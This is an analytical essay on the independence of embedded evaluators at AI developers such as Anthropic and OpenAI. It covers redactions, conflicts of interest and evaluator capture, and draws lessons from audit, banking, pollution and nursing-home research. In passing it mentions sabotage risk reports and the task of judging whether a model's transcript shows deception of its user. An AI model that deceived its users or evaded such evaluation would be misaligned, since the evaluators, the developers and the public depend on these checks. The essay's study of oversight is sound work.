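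Evaluators used to have less formal protection. METR's first work with Anthropic and OpenAI was a set of informal pilots without firm commitments on access, according to a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. By early 2026, METR was reviewing Anthropic's own risk reports and describing what the public versions left out. For example, METR (2026) read the unredacted sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and summarised the redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from about the same time, noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence. The review did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

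OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

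The right lets readers know that evidence is missing, much as knowing that a report was due lets them notice when none appears. It also gives a developer a reason to redact less, since large redactions will attract attention. But readers still can't tell whether the missing evidence supports the report's conclusions. METR found some of the November redactions difficult even to describe without revealing what it had to conceal. Readers of a heavily redacted report have to take the evaluator's word for its conclusions instead of the developer's. METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes.

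### When an employee is the source

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a separate rule for information from conversations with employees. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish this information unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

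Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team stopped reading a certain kind of alert in August. If the logs show hundreds of unopened alerts, Apollo can report them. If no such logs exist, Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declines, the public would learn that the company had refused to confirm something about its monitoring, but not what the engineer said. OpenAI might have refused because she was wrong, because it couldn't find out whether she was right, or because she was right and the fact was embarrassing.

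The rule has a sensible purpose, since a claim based on one employee's faulty memory can do a company a lot of harm. But it most restricts claims about conduct that leaves few records, such as managers discouraging bad news, and it lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm statements about its own conduct. To request an attestation, Apollo would have to tell OpenAI roughly what it had heard, and if the team was small, OpenAI might guess who had said it. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that formal conversations must also go on record. Employees who understand these conditions may prefer not to speak to Apollo.

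Anthropic is more relaxed, at least in its announcement. It encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

### Does secrecy keep staff candid?

People sometimes defend secrecy by arguing that staff talk more freely to a monitor when the public will never read the monitor's report. The bank HSBC made this argument in an American court. In 2012 it had admitted to serious failures in its controls against money laundering and to breaching sanctions. Prosecutors agreed to defer the charges for five years if the bank paid about $1.9 billion, reformed itself and accepted an independent monitor.

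The monitor's report of early 2015 was about 1,000 pages long. A customer in a dispute with HSBC over his mortgage asked the court for a copy, and in 2016 Judge John Gleeson ordered its release with redactions. HSBC and the Justice Department appealed. They argued, among other things, that employees would be less candid with the monitor if the report became public, and that criminals could exploit the weaknesses it described. In July 2017, in *United States v. HSBC Bank USA*, a federal appeals court in New York kept the report sealed.

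The court held that the report was not a "judicial document", a type of record the public has a presumptive right to see, because the judge had no continuing role in supervising the agreement between the bank and the prosecutors. It did not find that publication would silence employees. The bank and the prosecutors both thought this argument was worth making, but the case provides no evidence that they were right.

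The argument is weaker than it looks, because an employee who reports that her manager ignores warnings probably fears the manager more than press coverage. Sealing the report didn't protect HSBC's staff from their managers, since the bank itself received it. A monitor can protect its sources better by interviewing them in private, leaving out their names and combining their accounts, and it can then publish what it found. In its November report, METR included what employees had told it about hiring and productivity without naming them.

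Still, those employees were discussing how fast their work was going, not accusing anyone of misconduct, and Anthropic could redact whatever they said. Staff may be more guarded about a failure that could expose their employer to lawsuits or reduce the value of their own shares, even if they stay anonymous. Secrecy might help them speak openly in such cases, but a monitor could still publish the finding later or in less detail, which would keep much less from the public than sealing the whole report.

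Secrecy also harmed the public less at HSBC than it would at an AI developer. Prosecutors read the full report and could have revived the charges if the bank had failed to reform. They also filed a public summary, which described the bank's progress as too slow. If an AI developer vetoes an evaluator's critical report, the evaluator and the developer may be the only ones who have read it.

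## Do evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill report bad news?

An evaluator that is free to publish may still soften a report if it depends on the developer for money, other business or future access, or if its staff have friends there or hope to work there.

### How evaluators come to depend on developers

Payment is the most obvious way an evaluator can come to depend on a developer's goodwill. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" METR avoids this problem by refusing payment, as it did for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepts free computing. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR acknowledged that the free computing and its work with unreleased models "incentivize" a "cordial relationship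 with AI companies".

An evaluating firm can also depend on its client for work unrelated to the evaluation. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other services to the company, which collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. An auditor in that position who objects to the accounts can lose the other work as well as the audit.

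Future access matters even to evaluators who take no money, because they can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio had agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but received four. Evaluators often need at least 20, according to the standard SecureBio follows. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall.

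Individual evaluators may also want to work for the developer one day. This could make them lenient, but it could also make them thorough, since companies hire people who have shown skill. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs in periods of intense enforcement. They concluded that this doesn't fit the idea that regulators simply trade leniency for jobs.

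Finally, people who work together become friends. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) appreciates this candour but argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. Embedding makes such ties more likely, because evaluators share an office for months with the staff they examine.

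### When silence pays both sides

Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, a *principal* (such as a factory owner) employs an *agent* (a worker) to do some work and a *supervisor* (a foreman) to report on it. The worker knows whether the job is easy or hard, but the owner doesn't. The foreman sometimes obtains proof of which it is and sometimes learns nothing. He can hide this proof but can't forge it.

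If the owner can't tell how hard the job is, a worker with an easy job can earn more than the job requires. He would lose the extra money if the owner saw proof that the job is easy, so he is willing to pay the foreman part of it to claim that he learned nothing. Proof that the job is hard reaches the owner, because the worker wants her to see it. The evidence the foreman reports is therefore truthful but one-sided.

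With embedded evaluation, the public is the principal, the evaluator is the supervisor and the developer is the agent. Suppose that

- *L* is what an adverse report would cost the developer
- *k* is the value to the evaluator of each dollar the developer spends on favours
- *R* is what the evaluator would lose by hiding the finding, including its reputation and self-respect

Both sides can gain from silence if *kL* > *R*. The value of *k* is usually below 1, because the developer has to disguise a favour, for example as an unrelated contract.

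Suppose a report would cost the developer $20 million (*L*), *k* is 0.2 and *R* is $1 million. The developer could spend $10 million on a contract worth $2 million to the evaluator. The developer would then be $10 million better off and the evaluator $1 million better off, at the public's expense. Preventing this would require raising *R* above $4 million, or reducing *k* below 0.05 or *L* below $5 million.

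In Tirole's model, the owner can raise *R* by paying the foreman for proof. The public doesn't pay AI evaluators, so those who hide a finding mainly lose their reputation, their donors' support and their self-respect. Rules against other business with the developer reduce *k*. Letting the developer fix a flaw before the report is published might reduce *L*, but the public would then learn of the flaw later.

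The stakes for AI developers could be far higher than in this example. If an adverse report lowered a trillion-dollar valuation by 0.1%, the owners would lose $1 billion. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to CNBC. That is about 7% of the owners' loss. There is no public evidence that a developer has offered METR or any other embedded evaluator a favour in return for silence.

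A developer doesn't need to make an offer, since an evaluator who wants to be invited back already has a reason to soften its report. That reason is stronger when the two will work together repeatedly, which favors short relationships, but evaluators learn a lot from long ones. OpenAI wants "sustained relationships built on trusted access" with its outside testers, partly because such relationships help people keep up with new risks.

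### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that dependence changes what auditors report comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Highly polluting plants there had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose a private auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it directly. An auditor who reported high pollution could expect the plant to hire someone else the next year.

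Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample consisted of 473 plants. They randomly selected 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one. They made these changes:

- **Random assignment.** Plants no longer chose their auditors.
- **Central payment.** A common fund paid the auditors.
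- **Fixed fees.** Auditors received a set fee, so plants couldn't bargain over it.
- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent technical colleges returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.

In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors partly according to how well their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, false reporting was routine. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain as carelessness.

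Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a pollution reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully only at the plants under the new one, so the problem was mostly the old system.

The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread among plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator could fine or close a plant, so plant owners had reason to fear an accurate report.

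Because the researchers introduced the changes together, their main comparison can't separate the effect of each one. A developer that copied only the fixed fee would have little reason to expect an 80% improvement.

### Which changes AI developers could copy

| Change in Gujarat | Possible version for AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A third party draws each developer's evaluator from a list of qualified groups | Few groups qualify, and developers want to approve who sees their secrets |
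| Central payment | Developers pay into a fund, which hires the evaluators | Access and free computing still come from the developer |
| Fixed fees | The fund sets the price before the work starts | Nobody knows yet what a thorough assessment costs |
| Back-checks | A second team repeats a random part of the first team's work | The second team needs the same access |
| Pay for accuracy | Evaluators earn more if the second team confirms their results | Many findings about a model's aims have no agreed right answer |

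Central payment and fixed fees would be easiest to copy, because they require no new science and reveal no secrets. Anthropic already favours central payment in principle. It wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

Back-checks are feasible for some questions. METR and Apollo Research both have assignments involving OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so each could repeat a sample of the other's work if OpenAI agreed. They could check whether a transcript contains a deceptive act, much as the engineers in Gujarat checked a chimney. It would be harder to check a judgment that a model would not deceive anyone in future.

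Random assignment is probably the measure developers would find hardest to accept, and it may also matter most. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who reviews them, which Reuters reported as one of experts' main concerns about independence. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. A developer that selects agreeable people doesn't need to pressure anyone later. Drawing lots among three or four competent groups would prevent a group from losing its next assignment by displeasing the developer, although the groups and the developer would still know each other.

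In Gujarat, the second-year bonus depended on accuracy, so auditors gained nothing by exaggerating pollution. This suggests rewarding AI evaluators for accuracy too. Tirole's foreman can't invent evidence, but an AI evaluator can overstate what its evidence means, and a fund that paid extra for alarming findings would encourage this. Donors who worry about AI could have a similar effect on the nonprofits they support.

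### Familiar auditors record fewer problems

A study of factory inspections suggests that payment and familiarity also matter outside Gujarat. Companies that sell clothes, toys or electronics often send private auditors to check their suppliers for child labour, unsafe buildings, unpaid overtime and similar problems. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in 66 countries.

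Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also recorded fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before. Teams with less experience or training and all-male teams also recorded fewer violations.

The study was observational. The researchers adjusted for other differences among the audits, but a factory that pays for its own audit might be better run in ways the data don't capture. The finding about returning auditors could mean that they became lenient or that they looked less carefully at what they thought they already knew. Either way, the buyer would learn about fewer problems.

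Regularly replacing embedded evaluators would limit their familiarity with the AI developer's staff, but it would also lose experience, which helped the factory auditors find problems. One compromise is to replace a third of the team every few months. The newcomers would arrive without friends at the company, and the remaining members could tell them where the useful records are.

Auditors may also favour a client without realising it. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged a company's accounting in each of several ambiguous cases. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others imagined that a different company had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts, even though no fee was at stake.

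This kind of bias has more influence when evidence is ambiguous, as it often is in AI evaluation. Two honest people can read the same transcript and disagree about whether a model was deceiving its user or had made a mistake. A rule against bribes would not stop an evaluator who likes the engineers from sincerely preferring the kinder reading.

### What happened to resident bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners but admits the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, so regulators station examiners inside it. These examiners read internal reports, meet managers regularly and can demand records. A public body pays them, and the bank can't dismiss them.

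Bank examiners can become too deferential to the banks they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked the Columbia finance professor David Beim to investigate what its supervisors had missed. Beim's confidential 2009 report described a culture of deference to the banks. Examiners feared contradicting their own bosses, who weakened findings to reach consensus. One employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring expert examiners who would speak up.

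The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in late 2011, stationed her at Goldman Sachs and dismissed her about seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in 2014.

In one recording, the senior Fed official at Goldman described Goldman's deal with the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". After the examiners questioned Goldman about it, one of them worried that they might discourage Goldman from telling them about such deals in future. The Hugging Face investigators also worried about deterring AI developers from inviting outsiders in.

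Segarra had also concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding and that the Fed fired her for refusing. Goldman said it did have a policy.

The New York Fed "categorically" rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra for her performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 without a trial, so no court decided whose account was right. The Federal Reserve Board later began reviewing whether examiners' dissenting views reached senior decision makers. The recordings are evidence of how some examiners talked, but they cover one team over a few months, and journalists broadcast only selected parts.

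Other research suggests that close supervision works despite such problems. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks that were not among the largest in their own districts. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. The researchers' links to the New York Fed are a possible conflict of interest, although *The Journal of Finance* published the study after peer review.

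In 1983 a federal regulator of savings banks moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas and lost many of its staff, which suddenly weakened supervision. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found that savings banks in that district then took more risks and failed more often.

Both studies measure the amount of supervision but not how friendly the supervisors were. They are compatible with Beim's criticism, since a deferential examiner may still prevent a good deal of harm that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

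AI evaluators, who work at the developer's invitation, have fewer protections than bank examiners. There are also fewer of them. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff, while Anthropic has six people from METR. He still prefers this arrangement to no arrangement at all.

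METR has one advantage over bank examiners because it can publish. Examiners' findings are normally confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell when an examiner has become too lenient. However, METR's embedded team works apart from the rest of the organisation, and Clubic reports that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means that colleagues who don't share an office with Anthropic's staff can't check the team's judgment against the evidence.

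### The open letter's minimum conditions

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking for "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators. As quoted in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, it set three minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation:

- leading AI companies should not own or govern it
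- it should not have "other significant commercial business" with them
- it should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings

The letter does not rule out all payment, and a flat fee would satisfy its third condition. None of the three conditions covers friendship, future jobs or renewed access, so an organisation could meet them all and still depend heavily on a developer's goodwill.

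### Accenture

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the same day. It pays Accenture directly for the evaluation work, citing "the importance and urgency of this work", according to AFP. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic described a better funding system in the same announcement.

The fees are probably the smaller problem. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Even if all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, it would be about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Accenture's reported annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture as a whole could afford to lose this, although the loss might be much harder for its AI business, Faculty.

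The companies' joint business group is a more serious conflict of interest. When they formed it, Anthropic (2025) announced a practice built around Claude and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture therefore earns money by persuading other companies to use the models that Faculty is to examine. A report that Claude was unsafe could hurt Accenture's sales, even if Anthropic took the finding well.

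This seems to breach the letter's second condition. It may still satisfy the test Anthropic published in October, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could survive without Anthropic, so it isn't dependent in that sense. But a firm can have a strong interest in a client's success without depending on that client for survival, and the letter's condition covers that case.

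The two companies have mostly answered by describing Accenture's qualifications. Accenture cites Faculty's experience in testing models for leading AI companies and its work for governments. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform the evaluation, and says that it remains responsible for the safety of its own models. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the arrangement isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers. When NPR asked about the conflict of interest, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture referred to the press releases, which don't address it.

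A separate team at Faculty whose pay doesn't depend on sales of Claude would reduce the problem. Accenture could also publish what it earns from the Claude business, so readers could judge the size of the conflict.

### Goodfire and METR

Goodfire's debugging work for OpenAI's researchers would create a conflict of interest if Goodfire later assessed a model it had helped repair, because it would partly be assessing its own work. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks it looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's interest in a takeover, which suggests that it values its independence, but remaining a separate company doesn't remove this conflict. The simplest solution is to treat Goodfire as a supplier and have someone else judge the results.

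METR comes closest to meeting the letter's conditions. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. According to AFP, METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which addresses the concern about payment better than the concern about personal ties.

METR also discloses a good deal about its dealings with developers. When it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, explained the differences in an appendix, and recommended that readers use the original. Readers can therefore see what changed after the two sides had talked. According to Tom's Guide, METR disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's later assessment of Claude Opus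 5.5, though METR approved the final text. Readers can't tell from that disclosure alone what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

METR has reported bad news about both OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's public risk report. These cases show that an evaluator who relies on free computing and continued access will sometimes criticise its host, but they don't show how many smaller criticisms METR softened or left out. In Gujarat, the researchers discovered the false readings only because someone else went back to the plants and measured again, and nobody has yet done the equivalent for an embedded evaluator's report.

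## Do organisations act more on findings from monitors they trust?

The trusting and the wary developer in the worked example both reasoned flawlessly, which real organisations rarely do. Embedded evaluation is very new, so the evidence on how organisations treat monitors they trust comes mostly from studies of nursing homes, tax disputes and government audits. People in these studies generally think better of monitors who treat them fairly, but it is much less certain whether they also fix more of the problems those monitors find.

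### Nursing homes that felt trusted

In 1987 the Australian government took over nursing home inspections from the states and introduced 31 standards for matters such as health care, privacy and safety. At least two inspectors, one of them a trained nurse, visited each home for an average of six and a half hours and rated it on every standard. They then talked with staff about the ratings and what the home should do about any problems. Inspectors returned to most of the homes about 18 months later.

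*Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1994) examines whether nursing home managers take advantage of inspectors who trust them. The study of 410 homes suggests the opposite, since compliance was more likely to improve if managers believed that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. A second visit let researchers see which homes had improved without relying on managers' claims.

This measures whether managers felt trusted, not whether they trusted the inspectors. A manager could feel trusted by an inspector she considered incompetent. Murphy (2004), in *The role of trust in nurturing compliance*, measured both in a survey of Australian taxpayers. People who felt that the tax authority treated them as trustworthy trusted it more, but the link was weak once Murphy accounted for how fair and neutral they thought it was (0.08 on a common scale, compared with 0.36 for fairness and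 0.30 for neutrality).

The inspectors may also have been able to tell which homes were about to get better or worse. Braithwaite and Makkai report that inspectors behaved more distrustfully towards homes at risk of slipping into poor care. They may likewise have been more relaxed with the managers of homes that were likely to improve, in which case the managers' feeling of being trusted would predict improvement without causing it.

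### Directors who felt heard

Makkai and Braithwaite returned to these homes in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (1996), which examined *procedural justice*, or how fair people think a decision process is, whether or not they like the result. After the second inspection, they asked the directors of nursing whether inspectors had been consistent and unbiased, respected their rights and listened to them, and how easy it was to get a mistake corrected. They had already asked the directors which of the first inspection's ratings they agreed with.

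On average, the directors agreed with 28.5 of the 31 ratings, but agreement did not significantly predict improvement. There was little disagreement to study, since 60% of directors accepted at least 30 ratings. Still, the result is consistent with the distinction between believing a finding and acting on it, since a director may accept that her home needs another night nurse but be unable to hire one.

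Overall fairness did not significantly predict improvement either. The main analysis covered 192 homes and adjusted for each home's first score. A home whose director was at the top of the fairness scale met an estimated 1.5 more standards at the second inspection than one whose director was at the bottom. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4 fewer standards to 5.4 more, so the study neither shows nor rules out that fairness helps.

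Of the six aspects of fairness tested, only control was associated with improvement. Homes improved more if their directors felt that inspectors had given them a chance to put their point of view and had taken notice of it. Makkai and Braithwaite say they had expected control to matter most, but they published that expectation together with the result. When six aspects are tested, the chance that at least one will look significant by luck can be as high as about one in four.

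Directors who had a say might also have talked the inspectors into better ratings. Makkai and Braithwaite think this unlikely because independent inspectors agreed closely when they rated the same 50 homes, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. But the correlations would be just as high if the same directors had persuaded all the inspectors.

Praise predicted improvement more clearly than control did. Inspectors reported how often they encouraged homes, for instance by giving credit for good work, and homes visited by teams that did so more often improved more. The directors' fear of sanctions made no measurable difference. The finding about praise is harder to dismiss because inspectors were reporting their own general habits, so a director's good mood after a favourable second inspection can't have affected it. But inspectors who like to praise may also like to give good ratings.

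The sample may also leave out the cases in which relations with inspectors were worst. By the second inspection, 103 of the 341 homes that inspectors revisited had a new director, and the researchers could not ask those directors how the first inspection had gone. Some of their predecessors may have left after a bad inspection.

### Taxpayers in a dispute

Nursing home directors were mostly satisfied with their inspectors, but Murphy studied people who had much more reason to be angry. In the 1990s, tens of thousands of Australians invested in schemes that offered large tax deductions. In one scheme, an investor paid A$10,000, borrowed A$30,000 from the promoter's finance company and claimed a deduction of A$40,000, which could bring a tax refund of up to A$19,400. The investor had to repay the loan only if the business made money.

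In 1998 the Australian Taxation Office concluded that people had joined such schemes mainly to avoid tax. It cancelled deductions going back up to six years and demanded the unpaid tax, with interest and penalties, from about 42,000 investors. Many of them said their own accountants had sold them the schemes as legal. Three and a half years later, more than half still refused to settle.

Murphy sent a questionnaire to a random sample of the investors and received 2,292 usable replies, a response rate of 43%. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust in the Tax Office was 2.4, compared with 3.0 among taxpayers generally. Those who trusted it less were more resistant to it. Whether people considered its decisions favourable to them explained 12% of the variation in resistance, and trust explained a further 23%. Trust also explained more of the variation than the amount each investor owed.

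These figures make trust look more important than self-interest, but Murphy measures resistance as an attitude, such as whether people think it is impossible to satisfy the Tax Office or that they need to take a stand against it. Her measure of trust includes whether they think the Tax Office takes advantage of vulnerable people. Anyone furious with the Tax Office would agree with all three statements, so part of the correlation between trust and resistance comes from overlap in the questions. The analysis does not compare the trust of investors who paid with that of investors who didn't.

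The dispute had also been going on for years before the survey, and 89% of the investors said the Tax Office's actions had damaged their trust. People who had already decided not to pay may have justified this to themselves by calling the Tax Office untrustworthy. Murphy tested this with a statistical model and found no significant effect of resistance on trust. But separating cause from effect with a single survey requires assuming that some influences don't exist. She acknowledges that, without knowing how much people trusted the Tax Office beforehand, she can't rule out other explanations.

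Murphy found that investors' trust in the Tax Office depended much more on whether they thought it was fair and neutral than on whether its decisions favoured them. If the same is true of AI developers, an evaluator could gain trust by hearing the developer's side and explaining its own methods, without softening any finding.

Murphy also summarises a 1993 study by Kim and Mauborgne that followed senior executives at subsidiaries of multinational companies over time. Executives who trusted head office complied more with its strategic decisions. Repeated surveys are better evidence of cause than a single one, but head office has authority over these executives, whereas an outside evaluator has none over an AI developer.

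### Government bodies under audit

National audit offices are in a position more like an embedded evaluator's. Besides checking accounts, they carry out *performance audits*, which examine whether public bodies use their money well. Norway's audit office reports to parliament and has no formal power to punish anyone, so it depends on others to act on its findings.

In *Political accountability and performance audit* (2013), Reichborn-Kjennerud analysed answers from 353 Norwegian civil servants. According to her later summary in *Resistance to Control* (2015), they tended to find an audit useful if they thought well of the report and the audit office, and if the auditors had taken their comments into account. This resembles the result about control in nursing homes, where people also responded better to a monitor who had listened to them.

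Different factors predicted whether the audited bodies changed anything. *Supreme Audit Institutions in a High-impact Context* (Johnsen, Reichborn-Kjennerud and colleagues, 2019) reviews research in several countries. In Norway and Estonia, media pressure and signals from political leaders helped determine an audit's impact, but in Canada media attention did not seem to matter. Norwegian bodies were also more likely to make changes they had already been planning. Estonian civil servants considered audits useful even though they led to few changes.

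Johnsen and colleagues then combined the Norwegian survey with new ones from Denmark, Finland and Sweden. Across the four countries, civil servants reported that audits had more impact when they considered the audit office legitimate and the audit good, but also when the audit had consequences in the media. A trusted auditor may therefore be more effective but still unable to do much alone.

The Norwegian results are not fully independent of one another, because *Performance audit as a contribution to change and improvement in public administration* (2017) relies mainly on the same 353 answers. The surveys also asked the same people to judge the audit and to report what happened afterwards. Someone who respects the auditors may remember more changes, or give the audit credit for changes that were already on the way.

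An American study from 1980, which Johnsen and colleagues quote, shows why trust sometimes matters little. It examined state audits, including some that had led to many changes. Auditors had mostly told officials things the officials already suspected, or knew but couldn't document. Similarly, engineers at an AI developer who already suspect that a monitoring system misses too much need an evaluator's report to convince their managers, whether or not they trust the evaluator themselves.

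### The people who decide

Those managers may be the hardest to persuade. In *Resistance to Control*, Reichborn-Kjennerud looked more closely at 217 of the Norwegian civil servants. People in ministries were more negative about performance audits than people in the agencies below them, and top executives were more negative than middle managers and other staff.

She had expected this because ministries and executives are the ones who must answer for bad results. An agency may even welcome criticism, since it could persuade the ministry to give it more money. Similarly, an AI developer's safety team could use an adverse report to argue for more staff, while the executive who has to delay a launch gets the blame. An evaluator on excellent terms with the safety team may know little about how much the executive trusts her.

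A survey on corporate compliance, *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, had a similar result. Rorie, Simpson and colleagues asked professionals how they would act in invented business situations. Their views on whether regulators were fair and legitimate affected their answers only if they had direct contact with regulators. Embedded evaluators have plenty of contact with technical staff, but a chief executive who reads a two-page summary of their findings may never have met them.

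Familiarity doesn't necessarily help either. Norwegian civil servants who had been through more audits were generally more negative about them. Perhaps repeated criticism makes people defensive, as Reichborn-Kjennerud had predicted, or perhaps auditors return more often to badly run bodies. Either way, AI developers and evaluators can't assume that trust will grow just because they work together longer.

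### Trust or an easier monitor?

A monitor who is easy to please will also appear to get better results. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes an American nursing home with rats, untrained staff and no medication records for a month. The inspectors thought it should probably close, but they did little because a lawyer for a nursing home had recently given them a hard time over another case and they didn't want to go through that again. Anyone who judged this home by the inspectors' actions against it would have thought it much better than it was.

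An organisation can also make the changes a monitor requests without solving the problem. Inspectors had earlier required the same home to set goals in its residents' care plans, and it complied by writing goals such as "Smoke in room only 3 days a week." Braithwaite and colleagues call this *ritualism*, following the prescribed procedure while losing sight of its purpose. A survey of whether the home had changed its care plans would have recorded the new goals as a success.

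The number of recommendations an AI developer adopts is a weak measure of how much it acts on an evaluator's findings. A developer could adopt nine out of ten by rewriting documents and decline the one that would delay a model. Research on trust would be more convincing if a third party checked whether the original problem still existed.

The nursing home studies partly meet this standard, because inspectors rated the homes and managers reported how the inspectors had treated them. The tax and audit surveys don't, so the results about control and praise are better evidence about action than Murphy's much larger correlation. But none of these studies assigned trust at random. Braithwaite and colleagues write in *Regulating Aged Care* that they could not run randomised trials of regulatory interventions.

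The Gujarat experiment was randomised but didn't measure trust. It does suggest that an organisation can respond to an accurate monitor it would not have picked, at least when a regulator can punish the organisation.

### Three kinds of trust, unevenly studied

The studies also use the word "trust" for quite different things.

| Study | What it measured | Closest kind of trust | What counted as a response |
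|---|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite and Makkai | Whether managers felt that inspectors trusted them | None directly | Change in inspectors' ratings |
| Makkai and Braithwaite | Whether directors thought inspections were fair and had a say in them | Fairness | Change in inspectors' ratings |
| Murphy | Whether taxpayers thought the Tax Office was honest and served everyone | Fairness | Attitudes to the Tax Office |
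| Johnsen and colleagues | Whether civil servants thought the audit office was legitimate and its audits were good | Fairness and competence | Effects that civil servants reported |

Research on trust focuses mostly on fairness, especially in studies of taxation. *Trust in Authorities and Power to Enforce Tax Compliance* (Wahl, Kastlunger and Kirchler, 2010) cites a definition of trust as the opinion that tax authorities "are benevolent and work beneficially for the common good". A taxpayer could hold this opinion and still think the authorities often make mistakes.

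Competence seems to matter as well. Anna Amirkhanyan's research on American nursing homes suggests that organisations are more likely to cooperate with regulators they consider fair and competent, according to American University. Distrust can also make a monitor less competent. In interviews published by NHS Providers, which represents English health service organisations, hospital leaders said they no longer trusted their inspectorate, the Care Quality Commission. Some had been proud to serve as specialist advisers on its inspection teams, but said they would not do so again because they disliked its "fault-finding attitude". NHS Providers has an interest in this criticism because the commission inspects its members. If the advisers did stay away, though, the commission lost expertise, and hospitals had more reason to doubt its findings.

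None of the studies in the table measured whether organisations trusted monitors to keep information confidential. A nursing home has few secrets that a competitor could use, so its response to inspectors is weak evidence of how a fear of leaks would affect an AI developer's response to a finding.

### When a fix is expensive

Many of the nursing home directors ran businesses, and the government could cut off a home's funding, but inspectors normally let a home stay open while it dealt with a problem. An adverse report on an AI model, however, could require the developer to delay its most important product while rivals release theirs. Trust is therefore more likely to influence whether a developer makes repairs that take a few engineers a week than whether it postpones a launch.

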